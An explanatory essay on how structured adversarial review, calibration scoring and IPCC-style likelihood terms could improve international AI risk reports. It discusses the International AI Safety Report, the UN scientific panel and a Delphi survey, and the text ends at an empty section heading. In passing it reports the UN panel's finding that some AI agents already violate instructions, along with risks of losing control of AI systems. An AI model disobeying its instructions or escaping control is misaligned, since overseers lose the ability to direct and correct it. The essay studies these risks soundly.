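# Structured adversarial review for international scientific assessments of AI risk

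## What is adversarial review, and what does it mean for a risk judgment to be calibrated?

Structured adversarial review is a way of testing a judgment before its authors publish it. Named people argue against the draft under rules fixed in advance, and the authors must answer them. Intelligence agencies have used versions of it for decades. It could also serve the international reports in which scientists advise governments on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Whether it would make those reports more accurate depends partly on the evidence and partly on what accuracy means for a statement such as "a 10% chance by 2030".

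An international scientific assessment is a report in which experts from many countries judge the existing evidence on a question for governments, without doing new research. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which weighs published literature and does not run models or take measurements (IPCC, 2024). United Nations University (2025) describes such bodies as "science-policy interfaces", which support policymaking without prescribing policy, and argues that separating assessment from regulation protects scientific credibility. AI now has two assessments of this kind. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, now in its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The other is the work of a 40-member United Nations panel, which has a mandate for "synthesizing and analysing existing research", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

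This way of working suits questions with a long record of measurement, but some of the most important AI questions have almost none. There are no past cases of an AI system escaping human control and killing a million people, so experts have no base rate (the frequency of an event in comparable past cases) to start from. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in a Delphi study, a survey with several anonymous rounds in which experts see one another's answers and may revise their own. For risks such as cybercrime, the experts could base their judgments on precedents. They disagreed more about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend), dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, which have no such precedents.

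AI also changes faster than assessors can write about it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that IPCC reports take years to complete. Bengio and colleagues worked much faster, but their February 2026 report still covers only research from before December 2025.

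Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues found that they keep much of this to themselves. The leading companies also use internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can examine. Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A lack of published evidence of danger is therefore weak evidence of either safety or danger, because the unpublished results could be worrying or reassuring.

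Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while governments that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Assessors therefore have to judge risks on limited evidence, and qualified people who do so reach very different conclusions.

### What experts disagree about

Two experts may give different figures for "a catastrophe from AI by 2030" because they disagree about how likely an event is, how severe it would be, or what counts as the event, and a single percentage does not separate these.

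In the Delphi study, each expert divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for every risk within their competence. Expected severity clustered around the middle level, but Saeri and colleagues report that the experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give catastrophe. The published averages don't show most of this disagreement. For dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of catastrophe was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval expresses uncertainty about the average, not the range of opinion, so individual experts' estimates can fall far outside it.

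Severity is how much harm an event would cause if it happened. Two people can both put the chance of a major AI-enabled attack on a power grid at 10% and still disagree about whether it would kill dozens of people or a hundred thousand. They can also agree on every fact and rank the harms differently. The Delphi scale put more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and "authoritarian lock-in" at the same level, and Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. No later observation could settle where lock-in belongs, because that depends on how much people value different things.

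A claim's deadline, conditions and severity threshold (the minimum harm required) determine what counts as the event. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after learning in pilot testing that some of the risks already do more than $10 billion of damage each year. With the lower threshold, experts would have been forecasting something that had already happened.

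Thresholds also make it hard to compare one set of experts with another. The Delphi panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies add no new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues compare this with forecasting tournaments, which gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But the threshold for catastrophe in one of those tournaments was 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study. The respondents also differed, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Nobody can tell from the figures alone how much of the gap is a real difference of belief.

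Risk estimates also depend on the conditions experts are asked to assume. When the Delphi experts assumed that governments and companies would make "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of those efforts short and acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies.

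*Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies disputes about AI risk more finely, as causal, forecast, factual, evaluative or definitional. For existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster), definitional differences make up only about 3% of the divergences in its data, while differences over causal models make up about 40% of the root disagreements. This is a reason to doubt that clearer wording would resolve most disputes. But definitional differences can easily go unnoticed in a survey, where two people may write "5%" about different events.

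A disagreement is worth sorting into parts before arguing about it, because each part needs separate treatment. An assessment's writers can fix the wording of a claim themselves, and they can state a scale of harm and let readers weigh it differently. Once both sides accept the same wording, the remaining difference is over probability, and this is where adversarial review might improve the judgment.

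### Ordinary review and adversarial review

International assessments already go through extensive review. Thousands of experts comment on IPCC drafts, and Review Editors check whether the authors have addressed the comments (IPCC, 2024). Outside specialists read early drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*, and government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then read a consolidated draft. The writers consider the feedback and "incorporate it where appropriate".

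This kind of review is good at catching errors, missing literature and unclear sentences. But reviewers choose what to comment on, so a figure can pass review without anyone trying to refute it if each reviewer finds it plausible or assumes that someone better qualified will question it. An adversarial review requires someone to try to refute the figure.

Suppose a draft puts the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack killing more than a million people by 2030 at below 5%. Under adversarial review, one named person might have to build the best case for a higher figure and another the best case for a lower one, from the same evidence and by the same deadline. The authors would then have to change the figure or explain in writing why the objections fail. An ordinary reviewer could raise the same objections, but adversarial rules require someone to look for them and the authors to answer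 them.

An opponent in an adversarial review may be a devil's advocate, who is assigned to argue against a view whether or not they disagree with it. In an adversarial collaboration, people who do disagree work together after agreeing on what evidence would change their views. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration for the disagreements that their Delphi rounds exposed but could not resolve. Adversarial review tests a judgment that people have drawn from evidence. This differs from the "red-teaming" of AI models, which produces evidence about a system by having testers attack it to find its failures.

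A reviewer assigned to argue for a higher risk estimate will do so whether or not the draft's estimate is too low. The existence of such an argument is not evidence that the draft is wrong, and a skilful reviewer may talk a competent panel out of a sound judgment. Adversarial review therefore needs a measure of success other than persuasiveness.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A set of risk judgments is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the claims come true. For example, about 10% of the claims given a 10% probability come true. Calibration is a property of the whole set, so a single outcome shows very little about it. An event given a 10% probability will sometimes happen even if the forecaster is well calibrated.

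Meteorologists worked on this problem early because they forecast every day and soon learn the outcome. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) noted that checking weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because people could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast was. For yes-or-no claims, what is now called the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Because the differences are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

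Suppose two of twenty claims about AI come true. One panel gave each claim a 10% probability. Its squared error is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 for each true claim and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 for each false one. These add up to 1.62 + 0.18 = 1.80, and dividing by twenty gives a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A more alarmed panel gave each claim 30%. Its squared errors are 0.49 for each true claim and 0.09 for each false one, which add up to 0.98 + 1.62 = 2.60, for a score of 0.13. The second panel did worse overall because it lost more on the eighteen false claims than it gained on the two true ones.

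*How to measure metacognition*, an article on how well people judge their own accuracy, gives a standard way of taking the score apart:

Brier score = variance of the outcomes + calibration error − resolution

The variance depends only on how common the events are, so it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both panels. The calibration error is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the observed frequency. It is zero for the panel that said 10% and (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04 for the panel that said 30%, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

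Because of the variance term, Brier scores are comparable only when people have answered the same questions. *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions*, a study of scientists predicting whether a conference would accept their work, gives an example. If the acceptance rate is 25% and everyone predicts 25%, the score is 0.1875. Those predictions are perfectly calibrated, but they score worse than the miscalibrated predictions above (0.13) because the events are less rare.

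### Resolution

Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The panel that gave every claim 10% had no resolution. It knew how often such claims come true but not which ones would, so its judgments could not have helped a government with money to prepare for five dangers out of twenty choose which five. *Metacognition about the past and future*, an experiment in which people rated their confidence in their own answers, makes the same point about individuals, noting that someone who states their average success rate before every trial can be well calibrated without distinguishing one trial from another.

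Another panel might give 40% to five of the claims, including the two that come true, and 1% to the other fifteen. It would also be very nearly calibrated, because two in five is 40% and fifteen claims at 1% will most likely all turn out false. Its score would be 0.06. The table also includes a panel that gave every claim 1%.

| Probabilities given to the twenty claims | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
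|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 30% to every claim | 0.04 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1% to every claim | 0.008 | 0 | 0.098 |
| 40% to five claims, 1% to fifteen | below 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The row for 1% shows a weakness of the measure. That panel was too low by a factor of ten and received a penalty of 0.008, while the panel that said 30% was too high by a factor of three and received a penalty five times as large. The score depends on differences between probabilities, not ratios, so a tenfold error among small probabilities barely changes it. Yet AI experts disagree by factors of ten on such probabilities, and for a government the difference between a 1% and a 10% chance of a million deaths is enormous.

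Small samples also make calibration hard to check. If the twenty claims are independent and each has a 10% chance, there is about a 12% chance that none will come true, and a perfectly calibrated panel will then look too alarmed. Checking 1% claims takes hundreds of them. AI catastrophes are probably not independent, as Saeri and colleagues note of their own list. Direct evidence that a form of review improves calibration therefore has to come mostly from large numbers of questions that resolve soon, and applying that evidence to rare catastrophes is an extrapolation.

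Even so, the score can be used to judge a review without deciding which side is more convincing. A review helps if it moves judgments closer to what happened. More alarm, more caution or more agreement is not in itself an improvement. If opponents move a panel from 10% to either 30% or 1% on the twenty claims, they make its score worse. Or suppose that half the panel starts at 10% and half at 50%, and the review brings everyone to 30%. The members now agree, but the panel's average is still 30% and its score is still 0.13.

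## How do current AI risk reports handle disagreement among experts?

Reviewers can argue against a judgment only if the draft states one that could turn out to be wrong. The two international assessments of AI contain some such judgments about capabilities. But for the most serious harms, they mostly describe what could happen and note that experts disagree, without giving anyone's estimate of how likely the harm is.

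### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

A team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and two lead writers and several chapter leads work under him. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel, and the published list of nominators includes China but not the United States. The nominees gave "technical feedback only", and the writing team had full discretion over the content, so no government could block any of it.

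Outside specialists read the early drafts. The nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then commented. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. The writers and the Chair decided which comments to take up, and the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the result.

This arrangement is quick and protects the text from political bargaining. However, the published account of the process mentions no written replies to reviewers, and no one outside the writing team who checks how the writers handled objections, as Review Editors do at the IPCC. A reader cannot tell whether a reviewer challenged a particular sentence or why the writers kept it.

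The contributors hold a wide range of views. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree in public about how powerful and how dangerous AI will become. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points", but do not list the points or say who differs.

### How the writers word contested questions

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. This was a definite claim about the systems of early 2026, but it came with no estimate of how likely loss of control is by any later date. An expert who puts the chance by 2030 at 0.1% and one who puts it at 30% could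 both accept the wording.

The summary of job losses gives more detail: "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts." Some expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. Bengio and colleagues add that early evidence shows no effect on overall employment but some decline in demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations, such as writing. The summary does not specify how many economists hold each view or how large a "significant" reduction would be.

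Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that progress in AI capabilities through 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. These possibilities cover nearly everything that could happen, so no outcome could show the statement to be wrong.

The phrase "experts disagree" recurs throughout the chapter on 2030. Bengio and colleagues sometimes explain the reason for a disagreement. For example, better algorithms have let developers get two to six times as much performance each year from the same computing power, and experts disagree about whether this can last. According to Bengio and colleagues, the disagreement centres on whether shortages of energy and good data will force developers to change their methods. This explanation is useful because it points to evidence that could change someone's mind. But on how soon AI will advance in specialised fields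 such as science, they report disagreement about "the extent and timing" without describing the opposing positions.

Such wording is defensible because experts have no base rate for events like loss of control, giving a number could suggest more knowledge than anyone has, and more than 100 contributors would struggle to agree on one. But they could report the range of their views without agreeing on a number. Without the range, a government cannot tell whether the contributors' estimates differ by a factor of two or a thousand.

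### What the forecasts and scenarios add

For the 2026 edition, the writers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The institute supplied forecasts with numbers and dates.

In one of these, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would answer 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems correctly by 2027, and 75% by 2030. By July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had reported a top score of 88%. The panel's figure covers the first three levels of the test, so the two sets of problems may not match exactly. Still, AI seems to have passed the experts' midpoint for 2030 about four years early. One miss does not show that the forecasters are badly calibrated, but readers can identify the miss because the forecast gave numbers and dates. The introduction's statement that "most experts expect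 that AI will continue to improve" would have been right whether the score had reached 40% or 88%.

In another forecast, the institute asked how likely AI was to soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Much of their doubt therefore seems to be about whether AI will reach that level. Bengio and colleagues give no matching figure for the experts, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the groups this doubt explains.

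The OECD contributed four scenarios for 2030:

- Progress stalls, and AI quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably.
- Progress slows, and AI systems become useful assistants.
- Progress continues, and AI completes many professional tasks that take people a month.
- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

Each scenario includes an explanation of what would cause it and a historical comparison. For stalled progress, the comparison is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. These details help readers recognise which path AI is on, but the scenarios have no probabilities attached.

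Bengio defended planning without probability estimates at a press briefing on 1 July 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, he argued that governments need decisions that are "robust" to whichever scenario comes true. This approach works for measures that are cheap or useful in every scenario. But when an expensive measure is worthwhile only if AI progress accelerates, a government has to judge how likely acceleration is. A 2% chance would justify much less spending than a 40% chance.

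### The UN panel's report

The UN General Assembly gave its scientific panel an explicit mandate to document "consensus and disagreements". The 40 members serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations (2026), and released a preliminary report in July 2026. Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told the July briefing that members took office only in February and wrote the report in "about a month and a half".

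Ressa also described how the members settled their differences. In the United Nations transcript, she calls the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and says a group of 40 scientists builds "toward the center". The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, she says, and what remained was "the minimum we all agree on".

Suppose three members put the chance of some catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 30%. They can all agree that it is at least 1%, but a report that says only this would not tell readers that one member believes it is 30%. That member may be wrong, and the others may have had good reasons to resist a higher figure. A report that documents disagreement would include those reasons, which tend to be cut when members negotiate a minimum they can all accept.

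It is also unclear whether the report is a common minimum. In the disclaimer, members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" apparently means "unanimous". No member has to endorse every point. The report does not identify which findings some members reject, and it contains no dissenting statements.

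The panel describes loss of control in stronger terms than Bengio and colleagues did in February. It writes that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as they gain more freedom to act. It says there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence is accumulating that some already violate them. It also warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The stronger language might reflect five more months of evidence or just different drafting. Neither report gives probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether the underlying judgment changed.

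The two reports are also not independent. Bengio leads both projects, two other panel members (Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf) were senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the panel cites that report repeatedly, so their agreement should not count as two separate confirmations.

### Economic disagreement in the UN report

The panel handles disagreement best in its chapter on economics, where it reports forecasts of total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) that differ by a factor of ten or more. Conservative estimates put AI's contribution at less than 1% over ten years. Intermediate estimates have AI making the whole economy 5% to 7% larger over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

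The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. The survey separated disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about the economic effects of a given amount of progress, and found that most of the disagreement was about the effects. In the panel's words, "the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances".

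Bengio, the panel's co-chair, gave reporters the opposite explanation. He said economists typically reach different conclusions because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go". If he is right, a review should concentrate on forecasts of AI capabilities. On the survey's findings, however, settling those forecasts would leave most of the dispute unresolved. An assigned opponent could have asked the panel to reconcile Bengio's explanation with its report.

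An opponent might also have caught an inconsistency in the survey's headline figure. The main text describes 1.2% a year as AI's contribution to US productivity growth by 2030, but a footnote describes the same 1.2% as total productivity growth, much of which might happen without AI.

Evidence on jobs raises a similar problem. The panel contrasts a 15% relative fall in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect. It treats this difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But the US figure covers only one age group in the most affected jobs, so the results may differ partly because the studies measured different things.

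### The panel's open questions and its political standing

Near the end of the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- economy-wide productivity
- the labour market
- the use of AI by non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons
- environmental effects
- the global AI supply chain
- how well governance measures work
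- effects on individuals and society

On biological weapons, for example, the panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Most entries describe missing data. Only the productivity entry says that forecasts diverge and explains why. Loss of control is not on the list, although the panel presents the entries only as examples.

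The panel also lacks the support of the United States, where most leading AI companies are based. The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the United States called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It objected to the UN's role, not to any scientific finding, and two of the 40 members are from the United States. Still, a government that rejects the panel's authority has little reason to defer to a negotiated consensus, and it might take more notice of a judgment published with the best case against it.

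The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to the United Nations, and to issue shorter thematic briefs as developments arise. Possible subjects include child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of AI governance.

### Likelihood and confidence in the two reports

The UN panel's report has no scale linking words such as "likely" to probability ranges, and none for rating how well the evidence supports each finding. In the *International AI Safety Report*, neither the account of the method nor the chapter on 2030 includes such a scale. Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", which one reader may take to mean a 60% chance and another a 95% chance. The UN panel's phrase "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" could mean almost any probability above zero.

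The panel's list of open questions is a crude substitute for a confidence scale, since it separates the areas where the panel has no confident conclusions from everything else. But the panel does not define "confident" or rank its remaining findings, so a reader cannot tell whether it is more confident in its statements about cyberattacks or about loss of control.

### How far apart the estimates are

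The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues supplies numbers that the two reports leave out. Ben Bucknall and Malcolm Murray, who led chapters of the *International AI Safety Report*, also co-wrote the Delphi study, and many of the study's co-authors served on its expert panel. Specialists in this field will evidently give probabilities for extreme harms if asked.

The researchers recruited people with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. In September 2025, each expert rated the risks they said they knew about and could write down their reasons. In further rounds in October and November, the experts also saw one another's written reasons, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. The number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency in AI systems.

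This procedure exposes experts to opposing arguments without requiring them to reply. On misalignment, some experts wrote that AI has no goals of its own and that the risk is implausible with current designs. Others thought it unlikely but said it could become catastrophic very quickly. The survey form also filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but made it easy to leave a number unchanged. An expert who kept the same estimate for three rounds may have considered the objections and rejected them, or may not have considered them.

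The five-level severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
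| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

Any one kind of harm could make an event count as catastrophic. Besides deaths and financial losses, the top level included power failures across several countries and a "total surveillance state". An expert's probability of catastrophe therefore covers more than the probability of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss, and may have imagined different routes to it.

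Of the 18 risks to which the experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards, these five had the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Mean probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | With "pragmatic" safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
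| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of neighbouring risks means little. Their width also gives a rough estimate of how much individual experts disagreed. About 120 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If most of them answered, the width of the interval for that risk implies a standard deviation (roughly how far a typical answer lies from the mean) of about 25 percentage points. Since that is larger than the mean and nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have given low figures and a minority very high ones. For example, if three quarters of the experts had said 7% and a quarter had said 65%, the standard deviation would be about 25 points and the mean would be 21.5%, which is far from what any of them said.

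Saeri and colleagues warn against calculating an overall chance of catastrophe as if the risks were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated and the experts never estimated a joint probability. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The categories also overlap, since an AI-assisted biological attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the same few events account for most of the risk in every category, the overall chance could be close to the highest single figure, about 21.5%.

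### Comparison with forecasters

The Delphi study and the forecasting tournaments use different thresholds, so their estimates refer to different events. An AI-enabled attack that killed two million people, or a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody, would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in the tournament that required 800 million deaths. The same person could answer 15% in the Delphi study and 0.1% in that tournament without contradicting themselves.

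Saeri and colleagues describe the results of their Delphi study as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, because estimates of 2% and 20% would also qualify. The Metaculus question they cite covers 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Its threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than the Delphi study's, while its threshold for money is twice as high. Agreement between the two estimates would be little evidence that either is accurate.

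Saeri and colleagues also give several reasons to doubt their experts' calibration. The experts are specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Each expert rated only the risks in their own field, where their concern may be greatest. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The researchers write that the published probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and the 10% line is only a reference point for comparing risks.

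In their conclusion, Saeri and colleagues rely on the numbers more heavily than these caveats allow. They argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable under most frameworks for managing risk and call for urgent action. Those frameworks apply to the probability of an event, whereas the study measured the average belief of people who disagree widely about it. Urgent action may still be justified whether or not the true figure is above 10%, since even a 1% chance of a million deaths is serious.

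## What do the IPCC's likelihood and confidence terms mean, and how are they understood?

Unlike the two AI assessments, the IPCC ties words such as "likely" to numbers. It began to standardise these words for its third assessment report, in 2001. The four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out its current rules, which use two scales. Confidence terms rate how well supported a finding is, and likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability.

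### How an author uses the guidance

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to earlier versions. They suggest that each member of an author team write down a private assessment of the uncertainty before the team discusses a finding. The guidance does not require teams to do this or to publish the private assessments.

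The authors then rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Several consistent, independent lines of good evidence count as robust. The authors rate agreement separately, as low, medium or high.

Authors derive a confidence term (very low, low, medium, high or very high) from their ratings of evidence and agreement. They have no formula for this, but confidence should rise with both. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report those ratings without a confidence term. Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve "low confidence" and "very low confidence" for areas of major concern.

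Authors add a likelihood term only if they can support a probability, from statistics, models or a formal survey of experts. How far they can go depends on what they know:

| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly understood or nobody can measure them | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence, when possible |
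| The order of magnitude | Confidence, when possible |
| A range | A probability for the range when possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood term, if confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, if confidence is high or very high |

Under these rules, authors writing about loss of control of AI would probably not move beyond the first row. A formal survey such as the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues could in principle take them to the last row, but the rules require high confidence in a published distribution, which is unlikely when experts differ so widely. An AI assessment that copied the IPCC exactly would therefore leave out probabilities on the questions where experts disagree most.

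These are the likelihood terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The ranges overlap because all but the middle one extend to 0% or 100%. An event with a 97% chance is therefore "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely". An author may also call a one-in-a-million event "unlikely", although readers will reasonably assume that the author would have used a stronger term if one applied. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a specific range, such as 90–95%, or a full distribution when there is enough information for one. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not"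 when they mean that nobody knows.

Whichever terms they choose, authors should include a "traceable account" of how they got from the evidence to the finding. This would let an assigned opponent attack a particular step instead of the conclusion as a whole.

### The terms applied to a finding about ocean currents

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation is a system of currents that carries warm water north. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) quotes an IPCC finding, made with "high confidence", that an abrupt change or collapse of this system this century is "very unlikely" under the scenarios considered. Like the gravest claims about AI, this finding concerns a severe event with no modern precedent.

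"Very unlikely" means the authors put the probability at no more than 10%. "High confidence" means they think evidence and agreement support this judgment well. High confidence does not narrow the range, so the authors might believe the probability is 9% or 0.1%. The finding is also conditional on the scenarios, so if the world departs from all of them, a collapse would not be evidence against it.

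The wording leaves some doubt about what counts as the event. An earlier IPCC report used "very unlikely" for a "large abrupt transition" in the same currents. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) point out in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* that readers may disagree about that sentence because they have different ideas of "large" and "abrupt", even if they agree on the probability. AI assessments have the same problem with words such as "catastrophe", and a likelihood scale does not solve it.

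### How the public reads the terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por recruited 223 volunteers aged 18 to 71 from the University of Illinois community. The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each, they estimated the probability the authors had in mind and gave the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant. One group got no help, and another could open the IPCC's table at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

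Volunteers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely" and more than three times the IPCC's upper limit for "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70% in a sentence about past temperatures. Having the table available helped only a little. Of the ranges given by volunteers who could open it, 13.5% fell wholly within the IPCC's ranges, compared with 6.1% in the group without it.

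Including numbers in the text worked better, cutting the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. The median estimate for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, which was still too high. Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, although some sentences contained double negatives that might have confused people.

A much larger study gave similar results in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes how almost 11,000 people read eight IPCC sentences. One group had the IPCC's table, and the other saw the range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". These are the shares of estimates that agreed with the IPCC's definitions:

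| Term | With the table | With numbers beside the term |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Printing the numerical ranges alongside the terms raised overall agreement with the IPCC's definitions from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Agreement roughly doubled for the two extreme terms, but most readers still gave a figure outside the range printed in front of them. One of the researchers told reporters that people let their opinions influence their answers. In the smaller Illinois study, however, attitudes to climate change had no consistent relation to how people read the terms.

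Translation adds to the misunderstanding. *Lost in translation?* reports that British readers' interpretations of the terms differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, and Chinese readers' differed much more. Budescu reports that printing the numbers with the terms made interpretations more alike across languages. This is a strong reason for any international report to print them.

These participants were members of the public, and officials who use such reports at work may interpret the terms more accurately. If officials make the same errors, though, they will think a "very unlikely" catastrophe is several times more probable than the authors meant, so a panel could choose the correct term and still alarm its readers. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) puts the public's mean interpretation of "very unlikely" at 41%.

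"Unlikely" can also mislead people who read its probability correctly. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants for *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. In one, 481 UK residents took "unlikely" to mean about 24% on average and "there is a small possibility" about 19%. Yet 48% thought a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". Nearly everyone explained "unlikely" with reasons why the event would not happen, while most explained "a small possibility" with reasons why it might.

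In another of these experiments, participants saw projections attributed to the IPCC. They inferred more scientific agreement from "10–33%" than from "unlikely", although the wording did not affect their concern. If the word "unlikely" alone suggests that scientists disagree, readers of an AI report cannot tell which findings scientists actually dispute.

### How experts and IPCC authors use the terms

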